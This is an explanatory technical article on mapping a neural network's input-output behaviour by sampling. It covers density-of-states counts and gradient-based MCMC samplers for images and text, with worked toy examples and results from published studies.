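# Mapping a model's input-output behaviour by sampling: methods, cost and the limits set by the sampler

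## What is being measured when a model's outputs are sampled?

A trained neural network is a function from inputs to outputs. An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns a score for each class. A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns probabilities that determine how likely the whole sequence is. Developers usually evaluate a network on a test set of a few thousand labelled inputs. The network accepts far more inputs than that, and a good test score is compatible with almost any behaviour on the rest.

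A small literature, most of it from 2020 onwards, starts from outputs rather than inputs. Researchers fix an output, use a search procedure to look for inputs that produce it, and read through the results. More ambitious studies also estimate how many such inputs exist, which gives a rough picture of the whole mapping and not only the part covered by a test set. Much of the method comes from statistical physics, where researchers have long counted a system's possible arrangements by energy.

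### Counting inputs by their output

A small model might have four switches, each on or off, and output the number of switches that are on. Of its 2^4 = 16 possible settings, one gives the output 0, four give 1, six give 2, four give 3 and one gives 4. Nobody can write out such a list for a real network, so sampling methods estimate the counts.

The *input space* is the finite set of all inputs under consideration, such as the 16 settings, every 28 by 28 grey-scale image with pixel values from 0 to 255, or every sequence of 25 tokens from some vocabulary. The *output value*, z = f(x), is the number that the researcher studies for each input x. For a classifier with two classes, this is usually the logit, the raw score before the network's last step turns it into a probability. A large positive logit means a confident prediction of one class, a large negative logit means a confident prediction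 of the other, and zero means a tie. For a language model, the output value is usually the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it, averaged over the tokens. A low NLL means that the model assigns the text a high probability. Assigning equal probability to each of the 50,257 tokens that GPT-2 uses would give an NLL of ln 50,257, or about 10.8.

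The *output distribution*, rho(z), is the number of possible inputs that the model maps to the output z. Because a network returns real numbers, hardly any two images share exactly the same logit, so in practice rho(z) counts the inputs whose outputs fall into a narrow bin around z. Inputs sampled from one bin are that bin's *representative inputs*. Some papers divide rho(z) by the size of the input space and treat it as a probability, which rescales the curve without changing its shape. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) brought this quantity from physics into the study of neural networks in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, and several of the same people, at the University of California, San Diego and Los Alamos National Laboratory, wrote much of the later work on it.

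The counts soon become too large to handle, so researchers work with the *entropy*, S(z) = ln rho(z). For the switches, its values are 0, 1.39, 1.79, 1.39 and 0. The name comes from physics and can mislead, because S(z) is the logarithm of a count, not a measure of how uncertain the model is about an input. The counts add up to the size of the input space, so no S(z) can exceed the logarithm of that size, and neither can the difference in S between two non-empty bins. Estimates can be checked against these limits.

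### Does every input deserve one vote?

Each input adds one to its bin, whether it is a legible digit or television static. Physicists call this the principle of equal a priori probabilities. In *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) adopt it for their OmniInput method, arguing that without prior knowledge of what will arrive, all possible inputs should appear equally.

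Giving every input equal weight is hard to accept as a description of deployment. We may not know what users will type, but they will not type 25 tokens chosen uniformly at random. The weighting also depends on how the input is encoded. There are about e^271 sequences of 25 GPT-2 tokens, but only about e^259 sequences of 25 tokens from the 32,000-token vocabulary of the Llama language models. The same string can often be split into tokens in several ways, so some sentences are counted more than once. rho(z) therefore measures how many inputs in a given encoding lead to an output, which does not tell us how often that output will occur in use.

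How often a model produces a given output depends on how the inputs are weighted. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) specifies a probability for each token at each position and asks how often the output appears under those probabilities. A middle course is to weight inputs equally but count only some of them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) do this in *Model-diff*, a method for comparing two language models, because they consider most token sequences random noise and of little use for analysis. They count only sequences whose negative log-likelihood (NLL) falls in a chosen range, for instance 2.0 to 4.0 for GPT-2 texts of 25 tokens. Texts below that range tend to repeat one phrase, and texts well above it stop making sense. The counts depend on this range, which is set by human judgement.

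### Why not simply try them all?

A 28 by 28 image has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible values, so there are 256^784 possible images, or about e^4347 (10^1888). There are 50,257^25 of the 25-token GPT-2 sequences, or about 3 × 10^117. Complete enumeration is possible only for toy cases. Liu and colleagues built two of these to have a true answer to compare with. One uses black-and-white images of 5 by 5 pixels, of which there are 2^25, or about 34 million. The other uses sequences of eight decimal digits, of which there are 10^8. A machine evaluating a billion inputs a second would finish the digit sequences in a tenth of a second. The GPT-2 sequences would take it about 3 × 10^108 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 4 × 10^17 seconds.

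Drawing inputs at random reveals a model's common outputs, much as pollsters learn about millions of voters from a thousand, but it can miss rare ones. Suppose a model outputs the number of switches that are on. With four switches, a random setting has all of them on about once in 16 tries, but with a hundred switches this happens about once in 10^30 tries, so no feasible number of draws will show that the model can output 100.

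Real networks are like the hundred switches because the inputs people care about are so rare. Most of an image of a handwritten digit is black background, and the chance that a random image has pure black at even 100 given pixels is 256^-100, or roughly 10^-241. For text, suppose generously that 1,000 of the 50,257 tokens would make a sensible continuation at every position. The probability that a random sequence of 25 tokens makes sense throughout is then about 3 × 10^-43.

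Liu and colleagues estimated how common each output logit is across all possible images, using a small network they had trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Most images had a logit near -55, while the test images had logits between -20 and 12. By their estimate, images at -20 were rarer than those at the peak by a factor of e^2000, and images at 18 by a factor of e^5500. The second factor is too large, since only e^4347 images exist. The experiment is therefore better evidence that images at these logits are rare than of how rare they are. Even if the true factor at -20 were e^200, uniform sampling would have almost no chance of finding such an image.

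### Three things with one name

The "output distribution" here is the count rho(z), a single histogram for the entire input space. Both classifiers and language models have one. Someone who works with language models will probably take the term to mean the model's *next-token probabilities*, which are 50,257 numbers that add up to one and apply only to the particular text being continued.

A sampler adds another distribution, its *target*, which gives the probabilities with which it is designed to visit inputs. Whoever writes the sampler chooses the target, whereas the model and the input space determine the count. The target is usually p(x) proportional to exp(f(x)/T), or to exp(-NLL/T) when low values are the interesting ones. The *temperature* T sets how strongly the target favours high f(x) or low NLL.

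Count and target combine in a simple way. There are rho(z) inputs with output z, and each carries the weight exp(z/T), so the sampler sees the output z with probability rho(z) exp(z/T) / Z, where Z is the sum of rho(z) exp(z/T) over all z. Physicists call Z the partition function. *Partition Function Estimation Using Analog Quantum Processors* (2025) gives the same sum with a minus sign in the exponent, because physical systems prefer low energy. For the four switches one can work everything out:

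| Switches on (z) | rho(z) | S(z) | Share of uniform draws | Share at T = 1 | Share at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 6.3% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 4 | 1.39 | 25.0% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 6 | 1.79 | 37.5% | 23.2% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 4 | 1.39 | 25.0% | 42.0% | 32.6% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 6.3% | 28.6% | 60.2% |

At T = 1 the setting with all four switches on is the most favoured of the 16, but the sampler returns three more often than four because four different settings have three switches on. At T = 10 the preference almost disappears, and the all-on setting gets 7.6 per cent of visits. *Guided Data Generation for Understanding Model Behavior* (Kıral, Aydın and Birbil, 2025) gives a reason for using this exponential form of target. If one wants both a low average penalty and a wide spread over inputs, and T sets how much extra penalty is acceptable for more spread, the exponential target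 is the only distribution that achieves the best trade-off.

With language models the target and the next-token probabilities are easy to confuse, because at one temperature they agree. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a text gives the model's probability for the whole text. If the score in the exponent is the logarithm of that product, the target at T = 1 is exactly the model's own distribution over texts, and generating token by token samples from it with no search at all. (If the score is the per-token average over N tokens, the same point sits at T = 1/N, which is 0.04 for 25 tokens.)

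The temperature setting in chatbot software sharpens or flattens each next-token choice separately. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that sharpening each choice is not the same as sharpening the distribution over whole texts. The two methods give different results at temperatures other than 1. Their example uses two-token strings, but its probabilities add up to only 0.9, so the version here uses slightly different ones. Suppose "ab" has probability 0.44, "ba" and "bb" have 0.28 each, and "aa" never occurs. Halving the temperature from 1 squares the probabilities, which are then rescaled to add up to 1. Squaring the whole-string probabilities gives 0.194 for the one string that starts with a and 0.078 + 0.078 = 0.157 for the two that start with b, so a comes first 55 per cent of the time. The token-by-token setting instead squares the probabilities of the first token,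 0.44 and 0.56, to get 0.194 and 0.314, so a comes first only 38 per cent of the time. The results differ because the token-by-token setting squares the total probability of the strings starting with b, without taking account of how that total is split between them. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) makes the same distinction between a local change at each token and a global reweighting of complete texts.

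### Sampling in proportion to the output distribution

*Model-diff* aims to sample inputs in proportion to the output distribution. It draws an output value z with probability proportional to rho(z), then picks an input from that bin uniformly at random. With the switches, the value 2 comes up with probability 6/16, and each of the six settings that produce it then has a 1/6 chance of being picked, which gives each an overall probability of 1/16. The value 4 comes up with probability 1/16 and has only one setting, so that setting also has an overall probability of 1/16. The bin size always cancels, so the two-stage draw is equivalent to a uniform draw from the input space. If only the outputs 2 and 3 are allowed, it becomes a uniform draw from the ten settings that produce them.

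If the output value itself were picked uniformly instead, the all-on setting would turn up in a fifth of the draws and each two-on setting in a thirtieth. This even coverage of output values may be useful for browsing rare behaviour, and it is the aim of Wang-Landau sampling, a method from physics that also estimates the counts. It would be a poor basis for a statement about what most inputs do.

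The estimate of rho(z) is needed because a sampler collects too many of the inputs its target favours. Liu and colleagues checked this on the eight-digit sequences, where they could enumerate every input, and found that an ordinary sampler at T = 1 returned too many low-NLL inputs. The two-stage draw corrects this bias only if the estimate of rho(z) is right and the inputs collected in each bin are representative of all the inputs in that bin. If the sampler found only one part of a bin, the second stage draws uniformly from that part. The width of the bin also matters. At T = 0.01, the lowest temperature in Liu and colleagues' GPT-2 runs on 25 tokens, a target of exp(-NLL/T) favours the low edge of a bin only 0.01 wide over its high edge by a factor of e.

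### How a Markov chain visits inputs

All this requires a way to visit inputs with the target's frequencies, and the standard method is *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC). Monte Carlo refers to the use of random numbers, and a Markov chain is a sequence in which each item depends only on the one before it. The chain can start at any input, such as all four switches off. A *proposal* rule then picks a nearby input, for example by flipping one of the four switches at random. An acceptance rule determines whether the chain moves there or stays where it is. If it stays, the current input is counted again.

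The usual acceptance rule is that of Metropolis and Hastings. Write p(x) for the target and q(x'|x) for the probability that the proposal rule suggests x' when the chain stands at x. The chain moves from x to x' with probability

A = min(1, [p(x') q(x|x')] / [p(x) q(x'|x)]).

Only the ratio p(x')/p(x) appears, so the constant Z cancels. This makes the method usable, because computing Z would mean summing over the entire input space. The ratio of the q's corrects for asymmetric proposals. If the rule is more likely to propose x' from x than x from x', the chain would drift towards x' without the correction, which makes the chain accept that move less often.

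For the switches, each flip is proposed with the same probability as its reversal, 1/4, so the q's cancel. At T = 1 the chain therefore accepts every proposal to turn a switch on, and accepts a proposal to turn one off with probability 1/e, or about 0.37. To see why this yields the right frequencies, take a setting x and its neighbour x', which has one more switch on and e times the weight under the target. When the chain visits settings at the target's frequencies, it moves from x to x' at the rate p(x) × 1/4 × 1, and back at the rate e p(x) × 1/4 × 1/e, which is the same. Moves balance in this way between every pair of neighbours, so the frequencies don't change.

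Karan and Du explain that the chain also reaches the target from any start if two fairly mild conditions hold. First, it must be able to reach every state eventually. A rule that flips two switches at a time would fail, because if all switches start off, the chain never reaches a state with an odd number on. Second, the chain must not run in a fixed cycle. With single flips at infinite temperature, where all states are equally likely, the chain accepts every move and so alternates forever between even and odd numbers of switches on. At any finite temperature, occasional rejections break this alternation.

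The *mixing time* is the number of steps before the chain's position no longer depends on where it started. The switches mix quickly. Two chains at T = 1, one starting with every switch off and the other with every switch on, differ by four switches at first. After ten steps their averages differ by about 0.06 of a switch, and after twenty by less than 0.001. In practice, people discard an opening stretch of the chain, called the *burn-in*. Users of the sampler in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, for example, must set the number of burn-in steps.

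The guarantee holds in the long run but does not say how long that is. If the toy model is changed so that its output is 10 when all switches are off or all are on, and 0 otherwise, then at T = 1 the two extreme settings have equal weight, far greater than that of any other setting. Every move proposed from all-on lowers the output by 10 and is accepted with probability e^-10, so the chain needs about 22,000 steps on average to leave. Somebody who ran it for a thousand steps would see a steady record and would most likely conclude that only one such setting exists. This model has only 16 inputs, and Karan and Du note that mixing times can grow exponentially and that the problem is worse in high-dimensional spaces such as long token sequences. Burn-in does not help, because the chain looks settled long before it has converged.

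The choice of proposal rule therefore matters a great deal. Changing one pixel at random in an image of static will almost never produce a digit, so Liu and colleagues use the network's gradients to suggest changes. For text, Karan and Du cut the current text at a random position and use a language model to generate a new continuation. Both q's are then products of next-token probabilities, so the acceptance rule is easy to compute.

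### Where the idea came from

Physicists call rho(z) the *density of states*, which is the number of microscopic arrangements a system has at each energy. Liu and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to neural networks by treating each input as an arrangement and the network's output as its energy. The same tools can also count settings of a network's *weights*. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) uses Wang and Landau's 2001 algorithm to estimate how many of these settings reach a given accuracy on training and test data. Because the inputs are fixed and the networks vary, this density of states does not describe how one trained model responds across its input space.

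Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020), in *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron* (first circulated in 2019), studied what a single unit inside an image network responds to. Earlier work had mostly searched for the one image that excites a unit the most, although real photographs seldom produce such high activation. They defined the inverse set as all natural-looking images x for which the unit's activation lies between two chosen values, z1 ≤ f(x) ≤ z2. For a linear unit, this set is a slice of the cube of possible images. For a deep network, they approximated it by optimisation. A separate image-generating network supplies candidates, and the procedure pushes them as far apart from one another as it can while keeping each one's activation within the limits. In most of their experiments, they generated 500 images from ten starting images. The samples can show gradations that a single best image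 cannot. For a unit that represents volcanoes, the images with higher activation contained more lava and smoke.

They chose not to use MCMC because they found the existing version slow, short on variety and unable to control the activation. But their sample consists of images selected for being unlike the others, so the share that contain lava, for example, can't be used to infer how common lava is in the full set.

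*Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020; published at AAAI 2021) uses MCMC and does not weight all inputs equally. The user specifies a response, such as "50 per cent corgi, 50 per cent loaf of bread", and a distribution of realistic inputs. The sampler then searches for inputs that are plausible under that distribution and produce that response. Booth and colleagues argue that, among all possible images, those that produce a given response are mostly unnatural ones that nobody would encounter, so looking at them teaches little about the model's typical behaviour.

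Inputs that produce exactly the named response form an extremely thin set, and the target is zero everywhere else, so a chain outside the set has nothing to guide it. Booth and colleagues widened the set by multiplying each input's plausibility by a bell-shaped factor that is largest when the response matches the named one. The bell had a width of 0.05 on the confidence scale. A narrower bell keeps samples closer to the named response but makes sampling harder, the same trade-off that temperature controls elsewhere.

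On handwritten digits, the samples closely matched the requested confidence. When the request was for full confidence in a 4, the average confidence was 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The match was looser in computer-rendered scenes of simple objects, where the average for "two blue spheres" was 0.89, with a standard deviation of 0.25. In one scene with only cubes and cylinders, the classifier was 97.1 per cent confident that there was a sphere. Removing one small red cylinder reduced this to 0.1 per cent. When the researchers searched the test sets for confident mistakes and ambiguous cases, they found few, and most of those were human labelling errors.

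Some searches found nothing, including one for an image that the classifier rated as equally likely to be a 0 and a 7. Perhaps no plausible digit fits that description, since the two look so different. But ambiguous examples of any kind became rare when the generator of realistic images was replaced with one that makes sharper pictures, and one of the two proposed explanations is that the sharper generator keeps the chain from moving efficiently. An empty result alone doesn't show whether the model has no such inputs or the sampler failed to reach them.

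## How do gradient-based samplers choose which pixel or token to change?

A chain that starts from an image of a handwritten 3 and proposes changing one random pixel at a time moves very slowly. Most pixels are black background and many others lie inside the pen stroke, so a typical proposal adds a speck to the background or a hole to the stroke, and the acceptance rule usually rejects it. Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021) observe in *Oops I Took A Gradient* that the pixels likely to change are those at the edge of the digit. The edge differs from image to image, so a good proposal rule has to depend on the current input.

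A sampler can use the score f to choose which pixel or token to change. The formulas below use T = 1, so the target p(x) is proportional to exp(f(x)).

### Weighing every single change

Zanella (2017), in *Informed proposals for local MCMC in discrete spaces*, starts from the list of all inputs that differ from the current one by a single small change. A blind rule picks from this list uniformly. His locally informed proposals weigh each neighbour x' by its effect on the target:

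q(x'|x) = g(p(x')/p(x)) / W(x),

where g is some increasing function and W(x) is the sum of these weights over all neighbours of x.

The obvious choice, g(t) = t, proposes neighbours in proportion to their probability. It works badly because the Metropolis-Hastings step tends to reject the improvements this choice favours. If Δ = f(x') - f(x) is the change in score, the target ratio contributes exp(Δ) and the proposal ratio contributes exp(-Δ)/exp(Δ), so the chain accepts with probability min(1, exp(-Δ) W(x)/W(x')). Zanella shows that with small moves and no acceptance step, the chain would settle near p(x)² instead of p(x).

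Taking the square root, g(t) = √t, fixes this by giving each neighbour the weight exp(Δ/2). The proposal ratio is then exp(-Δ), which cancels the target ratio and leaves an acceptance probability of min(1, W(x)/W(x')). In a large input, one small change usually barely alters W, the sum over all neighbours, so this ratio is close to 1 and the chain accepts most proposals.

Zanella calls such rules locally balanced. The general condition is g(t) = t g(1/t), which t/(1+t) also satisfies. He proves that for any weighting function, some balanced one is at least as efficient, up to a factor that approaches 1 in high dimensions if each single change has little effect on its surroundings. He expects this to hold when each variable interacts with only a limited number of others. In an image classifier, every pixel can interact with every other, so the theorem is encouraging but doesn't strictly apply.

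The weights take a lot of computation because each step of the chain requires running the model on every neighbour. A 28 by 28 grey-scale image has 784 × 255 = 199,920 neighbours, and a sequence of 25 GPT-2 tokens has about 1.26 million. *Optimal Scaling for Locally Balanced Proposals in Discrete Spaces* (2022) gives this computation as the reason Zanella's method flips only one bit per step.

### Estimating all the effects from one gradient

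Grathwohl and colleagues found a substitute, called *Gibbs-with-Gradients*, that takes much less computation. A neural network is a smooth function of real numbers, even if we only feed it whole pixel values or whole tokens. One backward pass through the network computes its gradient at the current input, which gives the slope of f along every coordinate. Multiplying a slope by the size of a change along that coordinate estimates the change's effect on f.

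For inputs made of zeros and ones, the estimated effect of flipping coordinate i is

d_i = -(2x_i - 1) ∂f/∂x_i.

The factor in brackets only sets the sign, since a 0 can only go up and a 1 can only go down. The sampler then picks the coordinate to flip with probability

q(i|x) = exp(d_i/2) / Σ_j exp(d_j/2),

which is Zanella's square-root rule with estimates in place of true effects. For tokens, each position becomes a list of zeros with a single 1 at the current token (a *one-hot* vector). The estimated effect of switching to another token is the slope at that token's entry minus the slope at the current one. All 1.26 million estimates for a 25-token text come from one gradient.

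The sampler next computes the true score of the proposed input x', and the gradient there, and applies the Metropolis-Hastings rule, which here reads

A = min(1, exp(f(x') - f(x)) q(i|x') / q(i|x)).

For example, suppose a model has two binary inputs and computes f = (x1 + 2·x2)², and the chain is at (1,0), where f = 1. The slopes there are 2 for x1 and 4 for x2, so the estimated effect is -2 for switching x1 off and +4 for switching x2 on. The true effects are -1 and +8, because f curves upwards and the estimates assume it is linear. The sampler weights each switch by the exponential of half its estimated effect, which gives exp(-1) = 0.37 for x1 and exp(2) = 7.39 for x2. It therefore proposes switching x2 with probability 0.95 and x1 with probability 0.05.

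Suppose the sampler proposes x2. At (1,1) the slopes are 6 and 12, so the estimated effects of switching off are -6 and -12. The probability of proposing to switch x2 back off is exp(-6)/(exp(-3) + exp(-6)), or 0.047. The acceptance ratio is e^8 × 0.047/0.953 = e^5, or about 148, so the move is always accepted. The reverse move is proposed with probability 0.047 and accepted with probability 1/148. Multiplying the proposal and acceptance probabilities in each direction shows that the move up is e^8 times as likely as the move down. This is the ratio of the two target probabilities, so the balance is exact even though the gradient's estimate of the effect was off by half.

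Without the acceptance step the frequencies would be badly off:

| Setting (x1, x2) | f | Share under the target | Share without the acceptance step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0.03% | 2.5% |
| (0,1) | 4 | 0.7% | 47.5% |
| (1,1) | 9 | 99.3% | 49.8% |

Part of the error comes from the estimates. The rest comes from the rule always proposing a flip, so an uncorrected chain that reaches (1,1) has to leave on the next step.

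At (0,0) both slopes are zero, so the sampler picks each switch with probability one half, although one would raise f by 1 and the other by 4. The acceptance step keeps the long-run frequencies right, but it does not improve the proposals, so the chain takes longer to reach those frequencies.

Grathwohl and colleagues bound this loss. Their sampler is at least exp(-LD²/2) times as efficient per step as one that computes every effect exactly, where L is an upper limit on how fast the gradient can change and D is the length of the longest permitted move. (The bound leaves out a term that is usually small.) For a weakly coupled Ising model, a standard test problem from physics that represents a grid of magnets, the bound is 67 per cent whatever the size of the grid. For the two switches, L is 10 and D is 1, so the bound is only 0.7 per cent, though the sampler may do much better than this worst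 case. The gradient of a deep network can change so quickly that the bound is close to zero, so the case for using the method on such networks rests on experiments.

In experiments on a restricted Boltzmann machine (a simple generative network) trained on 784-pixel images of digits, the gradient-based sampler produced samples that matched those of a specialised sampler, which exploits the network's structure and can redraw all the pixels at once. The other general-purpose samplers did not match the specialised one.

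### Changing many coordinates at once

Gibbs-with-Gradients still changes only one pixel or token per step. Zhang, Liu and Liu (2022), in *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions*, change many at once by adapting a method for continuous variables. The Langevin algorithm moves x a short way up the gradient, by (α/2)∇f(x), and then adds Gaussian noise with variance α. With pixels or tokens, almost every landing point would be an invalid input. Zhang and colleagues keep the bell-shaped formula for the probability of landing at x' but allow only valid inputs:

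q(x'|x) ∝ exp(-‖x' - x - (α/2)∇f(x)‖² / 2α).

Normalising this looks hopeless, since there are as many possible x' as there are inputs. But the squared distance is a sum over coordinates, so the exponential is a product, and each coordinate gets its own small distribution:

q_i(x_i'|x) ∝ exp( ½ (∂f/∂x_i)(x_i' - x_i) - (x_i' - x_i)²/2α ).

The sampler draws all the coordinates independently and in parallel, using a single gradient. The first term in the exponent is half the estimated effect, as before. The second is a penalty for moving, and the step size α sets its strength. For a grey-scale pixel, the penalty grows with the change in shade. For one-hot tokens, it is the same for every replacement, because any two different one-hot vectors are equally far apart.

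In the two-switch model at (1,0), a step size of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 per flip. The chain then flips x2 with probability 0.73 and x1 with probability 0.12, and changes neither with probability 0.24. At a step size of 0.1, the penalty is 5 and the probability of changing neither rises to 0.95.

Because this sampler can now stay put, it can run without an acceptance step, which roughly halves the computation but introduces a bias. In the two-switch model, (0,1) should get 0.67 per cent of the visits, but the uncorrected chain gives it 2.4 per cent at a step size of 0.5 and 0.70 per cent at 0.1. Zhang and colleagues prove that when f is quadratic, as it is here, the bias shrinks to zero with the step size α, at a rate of exp(-1/2α). For other functions, a further error remains, which depends on how far the gradient is from linear.

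Small steps are a poor way to remove the bias, because a chain with steps small enough to make it negligible hardly moves. Du, Amini and colleagues (2024) prove in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* that, in the quadratic case, the mixing time grows exponentially as the step size α shrinks. Taking larger steps and keeping the acceptance step works better, up to the point where too many proposals are rejected.

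### Pixels that have to change together

Rhodes and Gutmann (2022), in *Enhanced gradient-based MCMC in discrete spaces*, independently arrived at the same sampler. They call it the norm-constrained gradient sampler because the penalty on distance replaces a strict limit on how many coordinates may change. They also add a way to handle interactions between coordinates. A gradient treats each coordinate as if the others were fixed. In the two-switch model at (0,0), flipping x1 alone adds 1 and flipping x2 alone adds 4, but flipping both adds 9. The extra 4 comes from the interaction, which the single effects don't include.

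A second-order approximation of f adds the term ½(x' - x)ᵀΣ(x' - x), where the matrix Σ has one entry for every pair of coordinates. With the right matrix, the approximation is exact for the two switches. For switching x2 on at (1,0), the term adds 4 to the gradient's estimate of 4, which gives the true value of 8. In general, though, the term makes the coordinates depend on one another, so the sampler can no longer draw them separately, and normalising the proposal becomes infeasible.

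Rhodes and Gutmann get round this with an auxiliary variable, a random vector z. They draw z from a Gaussian centred on a transformed copy of the current input, then propose x' given z. They choose the transformation so that the Gaussian contributes -½x'ᵀΣx' to the exponent, which cancels the term that couples the coordinates. The remaining exponent is linear in x' apart from a separate penalty for each coordinate, so the sampler can again draw all the coordinates in parallel. z still carries the information about interactions, and it shifts the odds of related coordinates together. Physicists call this the Hubbard-Stratonovich transform.

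Rhodes and Gutmann estimate the matrix from samples gathered during burn-in, and their procedure learns how strongly to apply it. If the learned strength is zero, the method reduces to a plain auxiliary-variable sampler, which resembles the norm-constrained one but needs extra computation. They report that their samplers beat Gibbs-with-Gradients across a range of problems. The same matrix is used across the entire input space, so it should help more if the same pixels go together everywhere than if the pattern for a 1 differs from the pattern for an 8. If the burn-in samples cover only one region, the matrix will describe only that region.

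### How large are the gains?

Zhang and colleagues tested their sampler on a 5 by 5 Ising grid. At a step size of 0.6, it changed an average of six of the 25 coordinates per step and accepted 52 per cent of proposals. A version of Gibbs-with-Gradients that changes up to six coordinates per step accepted 43 per cent and needed six times as much computation per step.

They also used the samplers to train energy-based models, networks that assign a score to every image. Training these models requires samples from their own distribution, so a better sampler should produce a better model. The table gives the log-likelihood of test images, where higher (closer to zero) is better. Gibbs sampling, the traditional method, redraws one coordinate at a time with the others fixed. The results for Gibbs sampling and Gibbs-with-Gradients come from Grathwohl and colleagues.

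| Test images | Gibbs | Gibbs-with-Gradients | Discrete Langevin, no acceptance step | Discrete Langevin, with acceptance step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static MNIST (digits) | -117.17 | -80.01 | -80.71 | -79.46 |
| Dynamic MNIST (digits) | -121.19 | -80.51 | -81.29 | -79.54 |
| Omniglot (letters) | -142.06 | -94.72 | -145.68 | -91.11 |
| Caltech Silhouettes | -163.50 | -96.20 | -100.52 | -87.82 |

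The biggest improvement comes from switching from Gibbs sampling to any sampler that uses gradients, with one exception. On Omniglot, the Langevin sampler without an acceptance step did worse than Gibbs sampling, but with the step it did best of all. The bias from omitting the step evidently matters in practice, and the results on digits don't show where it will matter.

For text, Zhang and colleagues masked a quarter of the words in 20 sentences and had each sampler fill the gaps using BERT, a language model trained to restore missing words. Self-BLEU measures how much the resulting sentences overlap, so a lower score means more variety. It fell from 86.8 with Gibbs sampling to 82.0 with Gibbs-with-Gradients and 72.6 with the corrected Langevin sampler, while a rough measure of quality fell from 23.8 to 21.9. More variety after 50 steps suggests faster movement, but it doesn't show that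 the frequencies are right, particularly since Zhang and colleagues kept only the five most likely of every 25 sentences.

All these figures come from researchers who were introducing their own method, chose the tasks, and either ran the competing methods themselves or quoted results for them. DISCS, a shared benchmark for discrete samplers, has existed since 2023, but a ranking on it would not settle which sampler suits a particular classifier or language model, because that depends heavily on how smooth the score is.

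### Text and the space between tokens

A language model first converts each token into a vector, its *embedding*. Several text samplers use this by moving through the continuous space of vectors, where the ordinary Langevin algorithm works, and then converting the result back into tokens. Du and colleagues examined three of these samplers and found that none samples from its intended distribution on a real language model.

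This matters more for counting inputs than for generating fluent text, because reweighting divides out the sampler's known bias. If the chain follows a different distribution, the division removes the wrong bias and the counts come out wrong, however long the chain runs.

The simplest version, roughly the approach of COLD (Qin and colleagues, 2022), lets the vectors take any value. The target gives each text a probability that depends on the score at one point, but a continuous sampler visits regions, and how often it visits each one also depends on the region's volume. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, but the score falls ten times more slowly around one of them. The sampler would spend ten times as long near that token in one dimension and a hundred times as long in two, and real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. The scores at points between tokens, which correspond to no text,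 therefore strongly affect which texts appear.

Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, keep the chain closer to real text. Their sampler, MuCoLA, takes a Langevin step and then moves each vector to the nearest token embedding. They had found that most highly rated solutions were garbled text without this projection. But MuCoLA has no acceptance step, and its moves depend only on gradients at the token embeddings. Du and colleagues point out that these gradients do not determine the scores. The chain would therefore behave the same way for two models with identical gradients at every token but different scores.

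In an example from Zhang and colleagues, x is either -1 or 1 and f(x) = 2ε sin(πx/2). The slope of f is zero at both points for any ε, although the target favours 1 over -1 by a factor of e^(4ε), about 55 for ε = 1. A gradient sampler without an acceptance step therefore visits the two points equally often. Adding that step, which uses the actual values of f, corrects the frequencies.

Adding an acceptance step to MuCoLA is impractical because the step requires the probability of proposing each text. In MuCoLA, this is the probability that a noisy vector lands closer to one particular embedding than to any other. Computing it requires integrating over an irregular region in hundreds of dimensions, which takes too much computation.

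Amini, Du and Cotterell (2023), in *Structured Voronoi Sampling*, tried to make the continuous approach exact. They divide the space into cells, each containing the points closest to one token, and spread each token's probability over its cell. The sampler then moves through the cells like a particle, with a rule for what happens at the boundaries. They prove that it satisfies detailed balance, the condition that moves between any two states cancel out. But spreading a probability over a cell correctly requires the cell's volume under a Gaussian, which is the same kind of infeasible integral. In a later paper, which is more reliable on this point, Du and colleagues, who include all three of these researchers, reported that the method assumes equal volumes for all cells. That holds for a symmetrical two-token vocabulary but is unrealistic for a real language model, where tokens with large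 cells would come up too often.

The p-NCG sampler works directly with tokens. It applies the discrete Langevin formula to embeddings, giving each token in the vocabulary a probability based on its estimated effect and its distance from the current token, and it keeps the acceptance step. With the usual squared distance, a few tokens with extreme embeddings spoiled the proposals for GPT-2, so p-NCG uses other measures of distance. A companion method, Gibbs with Langevin, proposes changing exactly one token at each step. It is useful late in a run, when p-NCG changes at most one token per step and proposes no change about 15 per cent of the time.

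Du and colleagues checked these claims on a toy model with two tokens, small enough to work out the true distribution. COLD was far from it. MuCoLA came fairly close at some step sizes but was not correct at any. Structured Voronoi Sampling did best, which is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the cells in this toy model are equal. On GPT-2, they compared the average score along each chain with the average over 2,000 texts generated directly from the model. The two corrected samplers reached the right average, while MuCoLA levelled off at a wrong one. A wrong average proves that a chain has failed, but a right one is weaker evidence of success because a chain confined to one topic could also reach it.

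In a more practical test, each method generated 140 restaurant reviews about a given type of food, and a separate classifier checked whether each review was about that food. The success rate was 58 per cent for MuCoLA, 92 per cent for Structured Voronoi Sampling, and 99 per cent for the combination of p-NCG and Gibbs with Langevin. The combined method was also the most fluent, with a perplexity (e to the power of the per-token NLL) of 5.2, against 13.9 for Structured Voronoi Sampling and 33.1 for MuCoLA. This is a small test on 20-token texts, but it is evidence against the suspicion that incorrect samplers might work better in practice.

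### Getting stuck in one region

A gradient describes the slope at the current input, so it doesn't help a sampler find a good region on the far side of a bad one. The earlier four-switch model had isolated peaks at all-on and all-off, and a chain needed about 22,000 steps to leave either one. Choosing more carefully which switch to flip would not have helped, because every flip from a peak is equally bad. Most recent work on discrete samplers deals with this problem.

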